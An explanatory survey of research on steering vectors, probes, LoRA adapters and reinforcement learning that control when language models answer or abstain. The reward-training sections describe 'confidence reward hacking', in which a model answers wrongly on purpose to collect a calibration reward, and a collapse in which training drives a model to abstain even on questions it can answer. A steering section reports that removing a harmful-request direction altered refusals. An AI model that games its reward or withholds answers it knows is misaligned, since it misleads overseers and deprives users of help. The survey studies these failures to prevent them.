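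The same direction is much more selective as a confidence score than as a steering vector. Lavi and colleagues also measured how far each activation pointed along v̂, without changing the activations, and classified a question as unanswerable if the result exceeded a threshold. This caught 83.6% of the unanswerable questions with Llama and 81.9% with Gemma. The average F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was 83.7% for Llama and 82.4% for Gemma.

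### Is it the direction or just the disturbance?

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations can change its behavior, so a steering experiment needs a random vector as a control. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) steered Qwen2 7B along a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. Raising the steering strength from −5 to +5 lowered the error rate by 9.1 percentage points. A random vector lowered it by 0.8 points, and a random vector perpendicular to the learned direction lowered it by 0.3 points.

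One steering vector may disrupt a model more than another of the same length, so comparing them at equal strength can be unfair. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) therefore set the strengths so that each vector changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount, measured as average Kullback–Leibler divergence. On questions that the models had answered wrongly and with little certainty, the learned vector raised abstention by 44 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 30 in Qwen3.5 9B and 18 in Gemma 3 12B. A random vector raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points respectively, so nearly a third of the effect in Qwen did not depend on having the right direction.

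The measured effect of steering also depends on how researchers count abstentions. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeated a published experiment that adds a direction for unknown entities, using 400 questions about people, films and other things the model did not know. Searching the replies for set phrases gave 130 abstentions without steering and 369 with it. Classifying the same replies by content gave 132 and 316, so the phrase search overcounted the steered model's abstentions by 53.

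### The contrast decides what the vector means

A difference of means picks up everything that differs on average between the two groups of questions, whether or not it has to do with abstaining. If the answerable questions come from one dataset and the unanswerable ones from another, the vector also contains differences in style and topic. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, avoided this with pairs of questions that differ in one phrase. They built three vectors for Qwen3 4B, from 64 pairs each:

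| Reason to abstain | Should abstain | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (an invented title) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Harmful request | Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock on a front door. | Write a tutorial on how to draft a weekly meal plan. |

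For all three reasons, vectors from matched pairs changed abstention more than vectors from unrelated datasets did. However, the test questions were built from the same kind of pairs, which may have favoured the matched vectors.

The three directions are mostly distinct. At the layers where they worked best, the cosine similarity between any two was between .09 and .19, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Even this small overlap caused steering with one vector to affect behavior tied to another. When asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, the model at first expressed doubt, but it made up an actress after Itai and colleagues subtracted the vector for harmful requests. Steering with the missing-knowledge vector also affected how often the model refused harmful requests. Anyone who subtracts a vector to reduce needless "I don't know" replies should therefore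 check that the model still refuses harmful requests.

Contrasting correct with incorrect answers gives another kind of vector, meant to change what the model answers rather than whether it answers. The one Cho and colleagues used changed how often the model was wrong from 56% without steering to 52% or 61%, depending on whether it was added or subtracted.

The two groups of questions used to build a steering vector may differ in ways their labels don't suggest. Sadeghi and Becker had each model answer 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, six times each. They labelled a question "unknown" if none of the six answers was correct, and subtracted the mean activation on the other questions from the mean on the unknown ones. But the models were free to say "I don't know", and these abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the unknown group. The vector therefore mainly separates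 questions on which the model already abstains from those it gets right. The Google DeepMind team's vector for Gemma, built from high-margin and low-margin questions, has a similar limitation.

It might seem better to steer with whichever direction best detects the property in question. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives back Δμ. A small λ helps to tell the groups apart by giving more weight to dimensions that vary little within each group. But a dimension that reliably distinguishes the groups can have little influence on the output. For truthfulness, the best detector had an AUROC of .96 to .98 but steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as Δμ when their side effects were equal. The difference was smaller for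 the "unknown" vector. In Llama, the detector raised abstention on uncertain errors by 32 points, compared with 44 for Δμ, and in Qwen and Gemma the two were about equal.

### Why a fixed vector moves the cutoff

Suppose that a model's logits are a linear function of the activation h at the steered layer, with a weight vector w_ans for answering and w_abs for abstaining. The margin between them on question q is

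m(q) = (w_ans − w_abs) · h(q)

The model answers if the margin is positive. Replacing h(q) by h(q) + a·v gives

m'(q) = m(q) + a(w_ans − w_abs) · v = m(q) + δ

The added term δ does not contain q, so it is the same for every question. The steered model answers when m(q) > −δ, exactly as if someone had moved the cutoff from 0 to −δ. Take four questions with margins of −2, −0.5, 1 and 3:

| Margin without steering | With δ = +1 | With δ = −1.5 |
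|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −3.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.5 |
| **Answered: 2 of 4** | **3 of 4** | **1 of 4** |

Coverage goes from 50% to 75% or 25%, but the order of the questions stays the same. If the model is wrong on the question with margin 3 and right on the one with margin 1, no value of δ will withhold the wrong answer and keep the right one.

The same δ also changes behaviour more for some questions than for others. If the model answers with probability σ(m) and otherwise abstains, δ = +1 raises the probability of answering from .38 to .62 for the question with m = −0.5, but only from .95 to .98 for the one with m = 3. Steering should therefore mostly affect questions near the cutoff.

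That is roughly what happened on PopQA. Sadeghi and Becker called an error uncertain if at most two of five sampled answers repeated it, and confident if at least four did. Steering towards "unknown" raised abstention by these numbers of percentage points:

| Answer without steering | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and uncertain | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Wrong and confident | +5 | +4 | +2 |
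| Correct | +7 | +3 | +1 |

In Gemma, steering withheld about 60 uncertain errors and a dozen confident ones, but also five correct answers out of 644. This is a good tradeoff, but it works because uncertain answers are usually wrong, and an outer gate can exploit that too. The vector gave almost no protection against confident errors. It also did not bring out knowledge that the model had failed to use. Where the model's main answer was wrong but a sampled one was right, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the errors in the three models, while a random vector corrected 6%, 6% and 9%.

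### Where the approximation fails

The derivation assumes a single weight vector for answering. In free text, the first token of an answer might be "Paris" for one question and "1987" for another, and v may raise one more than the other. Only the part of the shift that comes from abstaining, −a(w_abs · v), is then the same for every question. Multiple-choice questions fit this assumption better because every answer is one of a few letters.

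The nonlinear layers after the point of steering can also make the same vector affect questions differently. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, steering raised the number of abstentions from 132 to 316. The model switched from answering to abstaining on 197 questions, but it switched from abstaining to answering on 13, which a uniform shift towards abstaining could not have caused.

The approximation fails completely at extreme strengths. Transformers rescale the residual stream, so little of h remains when a·v is much larger than h. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that if the vector is added at every token of the prompt, the logits approach a limit that depends on v but not on the prompt. The four margins above would then converge to the same number, so the model would answer all four questions or none.

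### How strong should the push be?

For moderate strengths, Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which steering changes each token's logit at its own constant rate. As the strength increases, most tokens related to the target become more likely up to a peak and then less likely. For example, suppose a reply can begin in three ways. Before steering, an answer has a probability of .90, "Unfortunately" has .09 and "Unknown" has .01. Each unit of strength raises the logit of "Unfortunately" by 1 and that of "Unknown" by 2, and leaves the answer's logit unchanged.

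| Strength | Answer | "Unfortunately" | "Unknown" | Abstention in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .90 | .09 | .01 | .10 |
| 1 | .74 | .20 | .06 | .26 |
| 2 | .43 | .31 | .26 | .57 |
| 3 | .13 | .27 | .60 | .87 |
| 4 | .03 | .14 | .84 | .97 |

"Unfortunately" peaks at a steering strength of around 2, then declines as the faster-rising "Unknown" replaces it. Total abstention keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. A researcher who tracked only "Unfortunately" would wrongly conclude that strong steering makes the model abstain less, so it is safer to judge whole replies than to track one token.

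The harm to ordinary text prediction follows a different curve. For small strengths, the theory gives

increase in loss ≈ ½ · V · a²

where V measures how unevenly the vector changes the probabilities of different tokens. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the harm, while the effect on abstention grows roughly in proportion, so a weak push costs very little. At high strengths the loss levels off, because the output no longer depends on the prompt. Tests on eleven language models, with concepts such as joy and evil rather than abstention, showed the peaks and the loss curve. The S-shape also appeared in most cases, but at some settings the models began to produce strings of punctuation.

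Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the highest strength at which the output is still coherent and still depends on the prompt. Within that range, they suggest choosing the strength that has the largest effect while keeping the rise in loss within a fixed limit. For abstention, it would make sense to also limit the number of wrongly withheld answers, since a model can write fluently even if it abstains on every question.

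The right strength also depends on the layer. When Itai and colleagues steered Qwen3 4B in its early layers, the text often collapsed into repetition, but adding a vector of the same length in the middle layers changed abstention with little damage. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steered a vision-language model at a strength of 5. It got 27.3% of answerable questions right when steered at layer 24, but 0.1% at layer 16, where it abstained on practically everything.

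### Pushing some questions harder than others

A push that varies with the question can reorder the margins, which a fixed vector can't do. In the earlier example with margins of 1 and 3, suppose the model is right on the first question and wrong on the second. If a detector responds more strongly to the second question, so that it receives 88% of a push of −4 while the first receives 12%, the margins become 1 − 0.48 = 0.52 and 3 − 3.52 = −0.52. The model then gives the right answer and withholds the wrong one. This only works if the detector responds to something that the margin doesn't already reflect. If it simply responds more strongly to lower margins, the order stays the same and the push again only moves the cutoff.

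The simplest form of gating steers the model only on questions that a probe flags. When Sadeghi and Becker gated their "unknown" vector this way, the loss of correct answers in Llama fell from 7 points to 2, but only 65% of the added abstention on uncertain errors remained. In Qwen, the loss fell from 3 points to 0.8, and 84% of the added abstention remained. Gemma had lost so few correct answers without gating that there was little to improve. They also compared gating with weaker ungated steering that lost equally many correct answers. Gating added more abstention on uncertain errors in all three models, with 29 points against 25 in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen, and 17 against 15 in Gemma. However, the probe was not clearly the best detector. Sadeghi and Becker had required in advance that gating keep at least 80% of the added abstention and at least halve the loss of correct answers. The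 probe met this requirement only in Qwen, and flagging questions by the entropy of the first answer token met it only in Llama.

#### MERA: a push in proportion to the predicted error

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, present a method called MERA, which calculates a separate strength for each activation. It uses a linear probe that predicts the model's error, w·h, where the error is one minus the probability of the correct answer. It then looks for the smallest vector that brings the prediction down to a target θ:

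v = 0 if w·h ≤ θ

v = ((θ − w·h) / ‖w‖²) · w if w·h > θ

Say that θ is .4 and ‖w‖² is .25. An activation with a predicted error of .7 gets a push of −1.2w, which lowers the prediction by 1.2 × .25 = .3, exactly to the target. One with a predicted error of .5 gets −0.4w, and one at .3 gets nothing. (The paper also prints a one-line version of the formula that takes a maximum where it needs a minimum. Used as printed, it would steer only the activations that need no steering, and would raise their predicted error to the target.)

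To choose θ, the method tries ten values on a separate set of N calibration questions and keeps the one that raises accuracy most, provided that the gain exceeds

b = √( log(2K/δ) / 2N )

where K is the number of values tried and δ the accepted chance of being fooled by luck. With K = 10, δ = .01 and 1,000 questions, accuracy has to rise by more than 6.2 percentage points. If no value achieves this, MERA leaves the model unsteered. The paper calls this "abstention", but the model still answers every question. Coverage stays at 100% and no answer is wrongly withheld, so the possible cost is a correct answer that becomes wrong.

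Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were spam detection, yes/no questions, sentiment and two sets of exam questions, and they read off the models' answers in two ways. MERA improved 24 of the 60 results, left 34 unchanged and made 2 very slightly worse. In the best cases, it removed 87% of the errors in spam detection. On the exam questions, accuracy stayed the same in 19 of 24 cases. Steering at a fixed strength was much riskier, and with one kind of probe it reduced accuracy to zero in several cases.

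MERA is therefore designed to correct answers rather than to move the cutoff for giving them. It can also interfere with an outer gate, because it moves every activation above the target exactly to the target. Questions with predicted errors of .5 and .9 then have the same probe score after steering, so a gate that uses this probe should read the score before MERA is applied.

#### Dr. No: a gate on abstention features

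Hasanov and colleagues built Dr. No for models that answer questions about images. They start from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each activation down into a few active features out of a large dictionary (32,768 in this case), each with its own direction. To find the relevant features, they made 20,000 unanswerable questions from 5,000 answerable ones, for example by swapping the image or removing the correct option. They kept only cases in which the model had behaved correctly, and looked for features that were much more active when it abstained or when it answered. The three best of each kind give the steering vector:

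v = a · (sum of abstention directions − sum of answering directions)

A gate g between 0 and 1 then scales the vector for each question:

h' = h + g·v, with g = σ((u − u₀)/s)

The reading u is the average activity of the abstention features at the last token of the prompt. The value u₀ is the midpoint between the typical readings for abstaining and answering, and s is a quarter of the distance between them. A prompt with the typical reading for abstaining therefore gets σ(2) ≈ 88% of the push, and one with the typical reading for answering gets σ(−2) ≈ 12%. Steering adds about 1% to the running time.

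On UNK-VQA, a multiple-choice test that includes questions the image cannot answer, the results for the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA 1.6 were:

| Method | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Dr. No, strength 3 | 33.4% | 44.8% |
| Dr. No, strength 5 (chosen setting) | 31.5% | 50.3% |
| Dr. No, strength 7 | 29.5% | 54.4% |
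| Steering without the feature dictionary | 33.1% | 45.2% |
| Outer gate on predictive entropy | 29.0% | 49.8% |
| Constant of 1 added to the "Unanswerable" logit | 31.2% | 43.3% |
| Constant of 2 added to the "Unanswerable" logit | 29.4% | 53.8% |

At the chosen setting, the model abstained on 17 more per 100 unanswerable questions and correctly answered 6 fewer per 100 answerable ones. It did slightly better than the entropy gate on both measures. Randomly chosen features brought almost no improvement, so the choice of features matters. But steering without the dictionary gave practically the same result as Dr. No at strength 3.

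Adding a constant to the "Unanswerable" logit only moves the cutoff for abstaining. Hasanov and colleagues use a constant of 1 as their main comparison, and Dr. No does clearly better, abstaining 7 points more often on unanswerable questions with about the same accuracy on answerable ones. But a constant of 2 gives almost the same result as Dr. No at strength 7. The gated features were therefore better than a moved cutoff at choosing which questions to abstain on when the push toward abstention was moderate, but almost no better when it was strong.

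MM-UPD, another test with images, pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version and gives credit only if the model handles both correctly. Dr. No raised the average score from 38.4% to 44.4%, but an outer gate on the log-probability of the answer reached 48.1%. The outer gate gained most of its lead on questions whose correct option was missing. It withheld answers to 78.7% of these, against 40.9% for Dr. No, but accuracy on the answerable versions fell from 81.1% to 61.6%, while Dr. No kept it at 80.4%. Because the two methods withhold answers at such different rates, the scores do not show which one ranks questions better. Dr. No may have withheld so few answers because its internal gate depends on features that respond to a mismatch between image and question. The two still match when the correct option is missing, so these features are barely active and the model is steered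 only weakly.

Results on text also varied. When steered with features from unanswerable maths problems, Qwen3.5 2B abstained on 88.2% of unanswerable maths questions, up from 71.0%, and its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 71.3% to 69.2%. On MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts from several passages, steering gave a slightly worse balance between answering and abstaining than no steering.

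## How is a LoRA adapter trained to change when a model answers?

Researchers usually train an adapter for abstention in one of two ways. In supervised training, they find out which questions the model can answer, then train the adapter to answer those and reply "I don't know" to the rest. In reinforcement learning, they let the model respond freely, reward right answers, penalise wrong ones, and neither reward nor penalise abstaining. The labelling rule or the size of the penalty is meant to determine the model's internal threshold, but the threshold often ends up somewhere else, and a large penalty can teach a model to abstain on everything. A third method, CASAL, trains part of a single layer to reproduce the effect of a steering vector.

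The same training signals can update either an adapter or all of a model's weights. Several of the most informative experiments trained all the weights, and their results may not hold for adapters.

### Labelling questions as known or unknown

Supervised training has four steps:

1. Ask the original model each training question, once or several times, and compare its answers with the correct one.
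2. Label the question "known" if the model does well enough, and "unknown" if it does not.
3. Use the correct answer as the target reply for known questions and "I don't know" as the target for unknown ones.
4. Train the adapter to make the target replies more likely.

The last step minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of −log p over the tokens of the target reply, where p is the probability the model gives each token. If the model can't distinguish between 100 questions, of which 70 are known and 30 are unknown, the loss is lowest when it gives a 70% probability to answering and 30% to "I don't know". A model that always picks its more likely reply will then answer all 100.

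The adapters in recent studies are small. *Second Guess* (2026) uses rank 32 and trains on 8,000 to 10,000 multiple-choice questions per dataset. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) uses rank 16 on Qwen2.5 3B and trains for only 400 update steps. Its training labels depend on the evidence in the prompt rather than on the model's memory, so the adapter learns to abstain when the supplied passages are insufficient and to answer when they are complete.

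### How the labels set the threshold

Let q be the chance that the model gets a question right on a single attempt. If researchers label each question after one attempt, a share q of such questions will count as known. A perfectly trained model would therefore answer when q is above 50%. With ten attempts per question, they can move this threshold by choosing how many must be right:

| Rule for labelling a question "known" | Resulting threshold |
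|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 50% |
| Right on at least 3 of 10 | 26% |
| Right on at least 5 of 10 | 45% |
| Right on at least 7 of 10 | 64% |
| Right on at least 9 of 10 | 84% |
| Right on all 10 | 93% |

These values come from the binomial distribution. A cutoff of 7 gives 64% because a model with a 64% chance per attempt gets at least 7 right about half the time.

Many researchers also drop the questions in the middle. For example, they might label a question known if the model gets at least seven of ten attempts right, label it unknown if at least seven are wrong, and discard the rest. The threshold is still 50%, as it is with a single attempt, because a question the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly is equally likely to get either label. But the labels switch more sharply around that threshold. Among questions the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly,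 about 87% of those kept are labeled known, compared with 60% under the single-attempt rule. Dropping the middle therefore gives cleaner labels without making the model more cautious.

The mix of examples matters as well. If the training set contains k times as many known questions, relative to unknown ones, as the single-attempt labels would give, the odds that a target is an answer become

k · q/(1 − q)

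and the threshold moves to 1/(1 + k). Tripling the known questions (k = 3) lowers it from 50% to 25%, and tripling the unknown ones (k = 1/3) raises it to 75%.

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, saw this effect when they varied the share of known questions in a training set of 20,000. As the share rose, the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones. They conclude that this kind of training can't eliminate both needless abstention and wrong answers. They describe their method as supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Supervised fine-tuning can train an adapter or all the weights, so their results are evidence about labels rather than about LoRA.

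### Noisy labels

The calculations above assume that the model can learn q, but it has to infer q from the question, and the labels it learns from are sometimes misleading. A question can be mislabeled as known because the model guessed luckily, or as unknown because it formatted a correct answer badly. An and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's activations to predict whether it would answer correctly. The probe's AUROC fell below 0.6 near its decision boundary, so the labels there were close to random.

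GeoDe trains on only the 25% of questions farthest from this boundary and takes their labels from the probe. Its score combines how well the trained model keeps answering questions the original model got right with how well it abstains on those the original got wrong. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) also separates known from unknown test questions by whether the original model got them right. With Qwen3 8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA, GeoDe scored 77.6 out of 100. R-Tuning, which uses the ordinary labels, scored 75.0, and a version that kept only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers scored 76.2. Training on the 25% of questions nearest the boundary gave 73.2.

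The gain is small, and the combined score hides how often each model answers. In another test, An and colleagues gave the models passages that contained the answers and reported the shares of right and wrong replies, from which coverage and precision can be calculated:

| Method | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 71% |
| Prompt asking the model to abstain when uncertain | 76% | 76% |
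| R-Tuning | 73% | 84% |
| Probe labels, no filtering (probe read before the answer) | 80% | 84% |
| Probe labels, no filtering (probe read after the answer) | 67% | 82% |
| GeoDe (probe read before the answer) | 61% | 85% |
| GeoDe (probe read after the answer) | 65% | 86% |

The model in the last row has the best combined score, but whether it is the best model depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores 47 points per 100 questions, compared with 54 for the model trained on unfiltered probe labels, which has 80% coverage. If a wrong answer loses four points, the scores are 19 and 15. GeoDe may have produced a more cautious model rather than one that better recognises its own errors. Telling which would require comparing the models at the same coverage.

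Filtering also makes it harder to train a model to use a particular threshold. It discards the borderline questions, and the remaining examples provide little information about how confident the model should be before it answers.

### Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones

Reinforcement learning needs no known and unknown labels. A right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, so answering pays when q is above λ/(1 + λ). The table shows the expected reward for answering three questions under two penalties:

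| Chance of being right | λ = 1 (threshold 50%) | λ = 4.5 (threshold 82%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.40 | −2.85 |
| 60% | +0.20 | −1.20 |
| 90% | +0.80 | +0.45 |

A model that maximised its reward would answer the second question under the smaller penalty and abstain under the larger one. Including λ times as many unknown questions in supervised training has the same effect as the penalty, setting the threshold at λ/(1 + λ).

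The model learns by comparing several of its own responses to the same question. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trains a rank-16 LoRA adapter this way, with 48 responses to two questions in each update. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the other responses in its group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a group of four contains one right answer, two wrong ones and one abstention:

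| Response | Advantage with λ = 1 | Advantage with λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1.67 | +3.00 |
| Each wrong answer | −1.00 | −2.33 |
| Abstention | +0.33 | +1.67 |

The right answer gets the largest boost with both penalties, but the advantages of the three answers add up to −0.33 with the smaller penalty and −1.67 with the larger one. The larger penalty therefore pushes the model harder towards abstaining on this question.

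A model trained with a fixed penalty λ learns only one confidence threshold, as He et al. point out. They note that one method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each value of λ. *TruthRL* (2025) uses λ = 1.

### Why the penalty may not set the threshold

The penalty can't teach a model to abstain if the model never abstains during training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses rescaled payoffs of 1 − τ for a correct answer and −τ for a wrong one, so raising the threshold τ lowers the reward of every answer by the same amount. If every response in a group is an answer, the advantages don't change. The threshold therefore affects the adapter's training only through groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

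A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), creates another problem because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If seven of eight responses abstain and one is wrong, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 when λ = 1. When λ = 9, the penalty and the standard deviation are both nine times larger, so the advantage is still −2.65. If the one answer is right instead, its advantage is +2.65. The size of the penalty therefore doesn't affect the advantage, and the model learns to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

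*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens whenever answers are so rare that few groups contain more than one. With λ = 4.5, the threshold should be 82%, but when answers are that rare, training favours answering everything above 50%. The LoRA study avoids this because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. TruthRL isn't affected either, since its intended threshold is 50%.

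Other researchers give each question its own reward for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) sets this reward to 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the estimated chance of answering correctly. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one earns −1, a question with p̂ = .2 has an expected reward of −0.6 for answering and +0.6 for abstaining. This gap is twice as large as it would be with a fixed abstention reward of 0, so the model has a stronger incentive to abstain. The formula doesn't make the model more cautious, because answering and abstaining are both worth zero at p̂ = .5, which keeps the threshold at 50%.

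*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which deals with models that search for information, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for abstaining therefore equals the confidence threshold. If it is 0.7, answering has a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 70%. The method bases this reward on the model's earlier accuracy on each question and subtracts a penalty that changes during training, to stop the model from settling into a single behaviour.

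### How a model learns to abstain on everything

*KARL* (2026) describes models that collapse into abstaining under fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Once a model abstains in every response in a group, the rewards are equal, so the advantages are all zero and learning stops.

Che and colleagues explain why the usual safeguard in reinforcement learning, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, doesn't prevent a model from abstaining too much. The penalty discourages the model from moving away from the original model, as measured by the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities.

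Let the model answer a question with probability σ(v), where v is its leaning towards answering, v₀ is its original leaning and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The expected reward is σ(v) · m, where m = (1 + λ)q − λ is the value of answering. Training changes v in proportion to

σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the KL penalty. Both are multiplied by σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), which approaches zero as the model stops answering. The table shows this for a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, with λ = 4.5, β = .01 and an original answering probability of 88%:

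| Current chance of answering | Push from the reward | Push from the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | .11 | .005 |
| 1% | .0045 | .00065 |
| 0.01% | .000045 | .000011 |

Both pushes are towards answering, as they should be, but by the last row they are too weak to have much effect.

A question like this would never reach that point if the model learned about each question separately, because answering it pays. The trouble comes from what questions share. Suppose that 80% of the training questions have a 25% chance of a right answer and the rest have a 95% chance. With λ = 4.5, answering is worth −3.1 on a hard question and +0.7 on an easy one, or −2.4 on average. The collapse then happens as follows:

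1. The model starts out answering nearly everything and loses reward on most questions.
2. Training lowers its general tendency to answer, which affects hard and easy questions alike.
3. The model soon abstains on the easy questions too.
4. It now produces so few answers that it hardly ever earns a reward for a right one, and the KL penalty has lost its pull.

The average reward rises towards zero throughout training, with the gap shrinking roughly as 1/t after t steps, so the training curve looks like steady improvement. It makes sense to track coverage on questions the model can answer as well as the reward.

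The proof requires three conditions. Answering every question must lose reward on average, which happens when average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ). The questions must share a limited internal signal that governs whether the model answers. Abstaining must be a separate action available to the model during training. Within the class of models the proof covers, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse.

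### The collapse in real models

Che and colleagues tested this by training all the weights of Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy questions. The model's first token could only be a symbol for answering or one for abstaining, so they could read the exact probability of answering. They tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training set.

Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 100% to less than 1%. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. When forced to reply, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers. The result was the same in all three runs. A control experiment removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. At the end, the collapsed models had a reward gradient of zero and a KL penalty gradient of practically zero, while the reward gradient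 in the control had a norm of 108.

A single run with Qwen2.5 7B also collapsed within ten steps, even though the model started out more cautious. Its answer rate on easy questions stayed near zero for about 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. By the end, the median was back at 100%, but the average was only 65%, so some easy questions still mostly went unanswered. The collapse can therefore be temporary, but stopping this run after 5,000 steps would have left a model that answered almost no easy questions.

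The researchers chose the mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, and both models come from the same family. They did not test ordinary written refusals or train LoRA adapters. An adapter also shares its weights across questions, so the same mechanism could affect it, but these experiments don't show whether it would collapse as quickly.

### Moving the threshold out of training

Che and colleagues propose that the model should always answer during training and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. An outer gate then takes care of abstention after training. The reward is

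α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term, known as the Brier score, makes it best to report the true chance of being right.

The bonus α for correctness has to be greater than 1. Without the bonus, a model with a 30% chance of being right can expect a reward of at most 0.79 if it tries to answer correctly, but it can get 1.0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. With α = 2, trying to answer correctly raises the maximum expected reward to 1.39, while the reward for a deliberately wrong answer stays at 1.0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this strategy of answering wrongly on purpose "confidence reward hacking" and shows that it can arise on practical datasets.

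Tan and colleagues also show how such rewards relate to fixed penalties. The same answer can be graded under every possible threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) if it is wrong, counting the model as answering whenever c is above t. Weighting the thresholds by 2(1 − t) gives a total of 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the reward above with α = 1, apart from a constant. Training a confidence report is thus like training for all the thresholds at once, and the user can choose one afterwards.

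Che and colleagues also trained the full model rather than an adapter. With the 1.5B model, coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7B model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The confidence estimates came from a linear probe on the model's activations, so the results don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

### CASAL: training a layer to steer itself

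Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, avoid training on replies altogether. Their method, CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning), builds a steering vector and trains part of one layer to produce its effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, it works as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to each question. Label the question known if at least seven are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong, and drop the rest.
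2. Record the residual stream after layer 16 at the last token of each question. Subtract the mean for known questions from the mean for unknown ones to get the vector v.
3. Compute a target for each question by adding 4v to its activation if it is unknown and subtracting 4v if it is known.
4. Train a copy of part of the layer to turn the layer's usual input into these targets, by minimising the squared distance between its output and the target.
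5. Put the trained weights back into the model.

The targets move the two groups apart. If the groups' means were originally one unit apart, each group moves four units away from the other, so the means of the targets are nine units apart.

An ordinary steering vector pushes every question in the same direction, but the trained layer has to work out from its input which way to push. When known and unknown questions have similar activations, the squared error is lowest if the layer compromises. With equal weight on the two groups, the ideal push is

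4 · (2p − 1) · v

where p is the chance that a question with this activation is unknown. The push is 3.2v at p = .9, zero at p = .5 and −3.2v at p = .1. CASAL is therefore similar to a steering vector whose strength depends on a built-in detector. This means it can change which questions the model answers, as well as how many.

The equal weighting also affects where the push changes direction. TriviaQA has 97,000 known and 31,106 unknown questions for this model, so an ideal layer would start pushing towards abstention once 24% of the questions with a given activation were unknown. On PopQA, where most questions are unknown, this threshold would be 74%. The same training settings can therefore lead to very different levels of caution, depending on the dataset.

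### What CASAL achieved

Yang and colleagues compared CASAL with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. They describe all three as LoRA-based. The adapters for supervised fine-tuning and DPO had rank 8. The researchers write that they attached these adapters "when enabled", so some of the results may come from runs without an adapter.

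They trained on TriviaQA questions based on Wikipedia and tested on questions based on other web pages. The last two columns are calculated from the numbers of known and unknown questions in the web set, leaving out the questions in between:

| Method | Unknown questions answered | Known questions refused | Coverage | Share of answers that went to known questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.7% | 7.9% | 81% | 83% |
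| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.4% | 15.1% | 72% | 87% |
| DPO | 33.8% | 16.3% | 70% | 87% |
| GRPO | 33.1% | 18.1% | 69% | 87% |
| CASAL (part of one layer) | 32.4% | 11.7% | 73% | 88% |

CASAL did slightly better than all three baselines on coverage and on the share of answers that went to known questions. Its main advantage was refusing fewer known questions.

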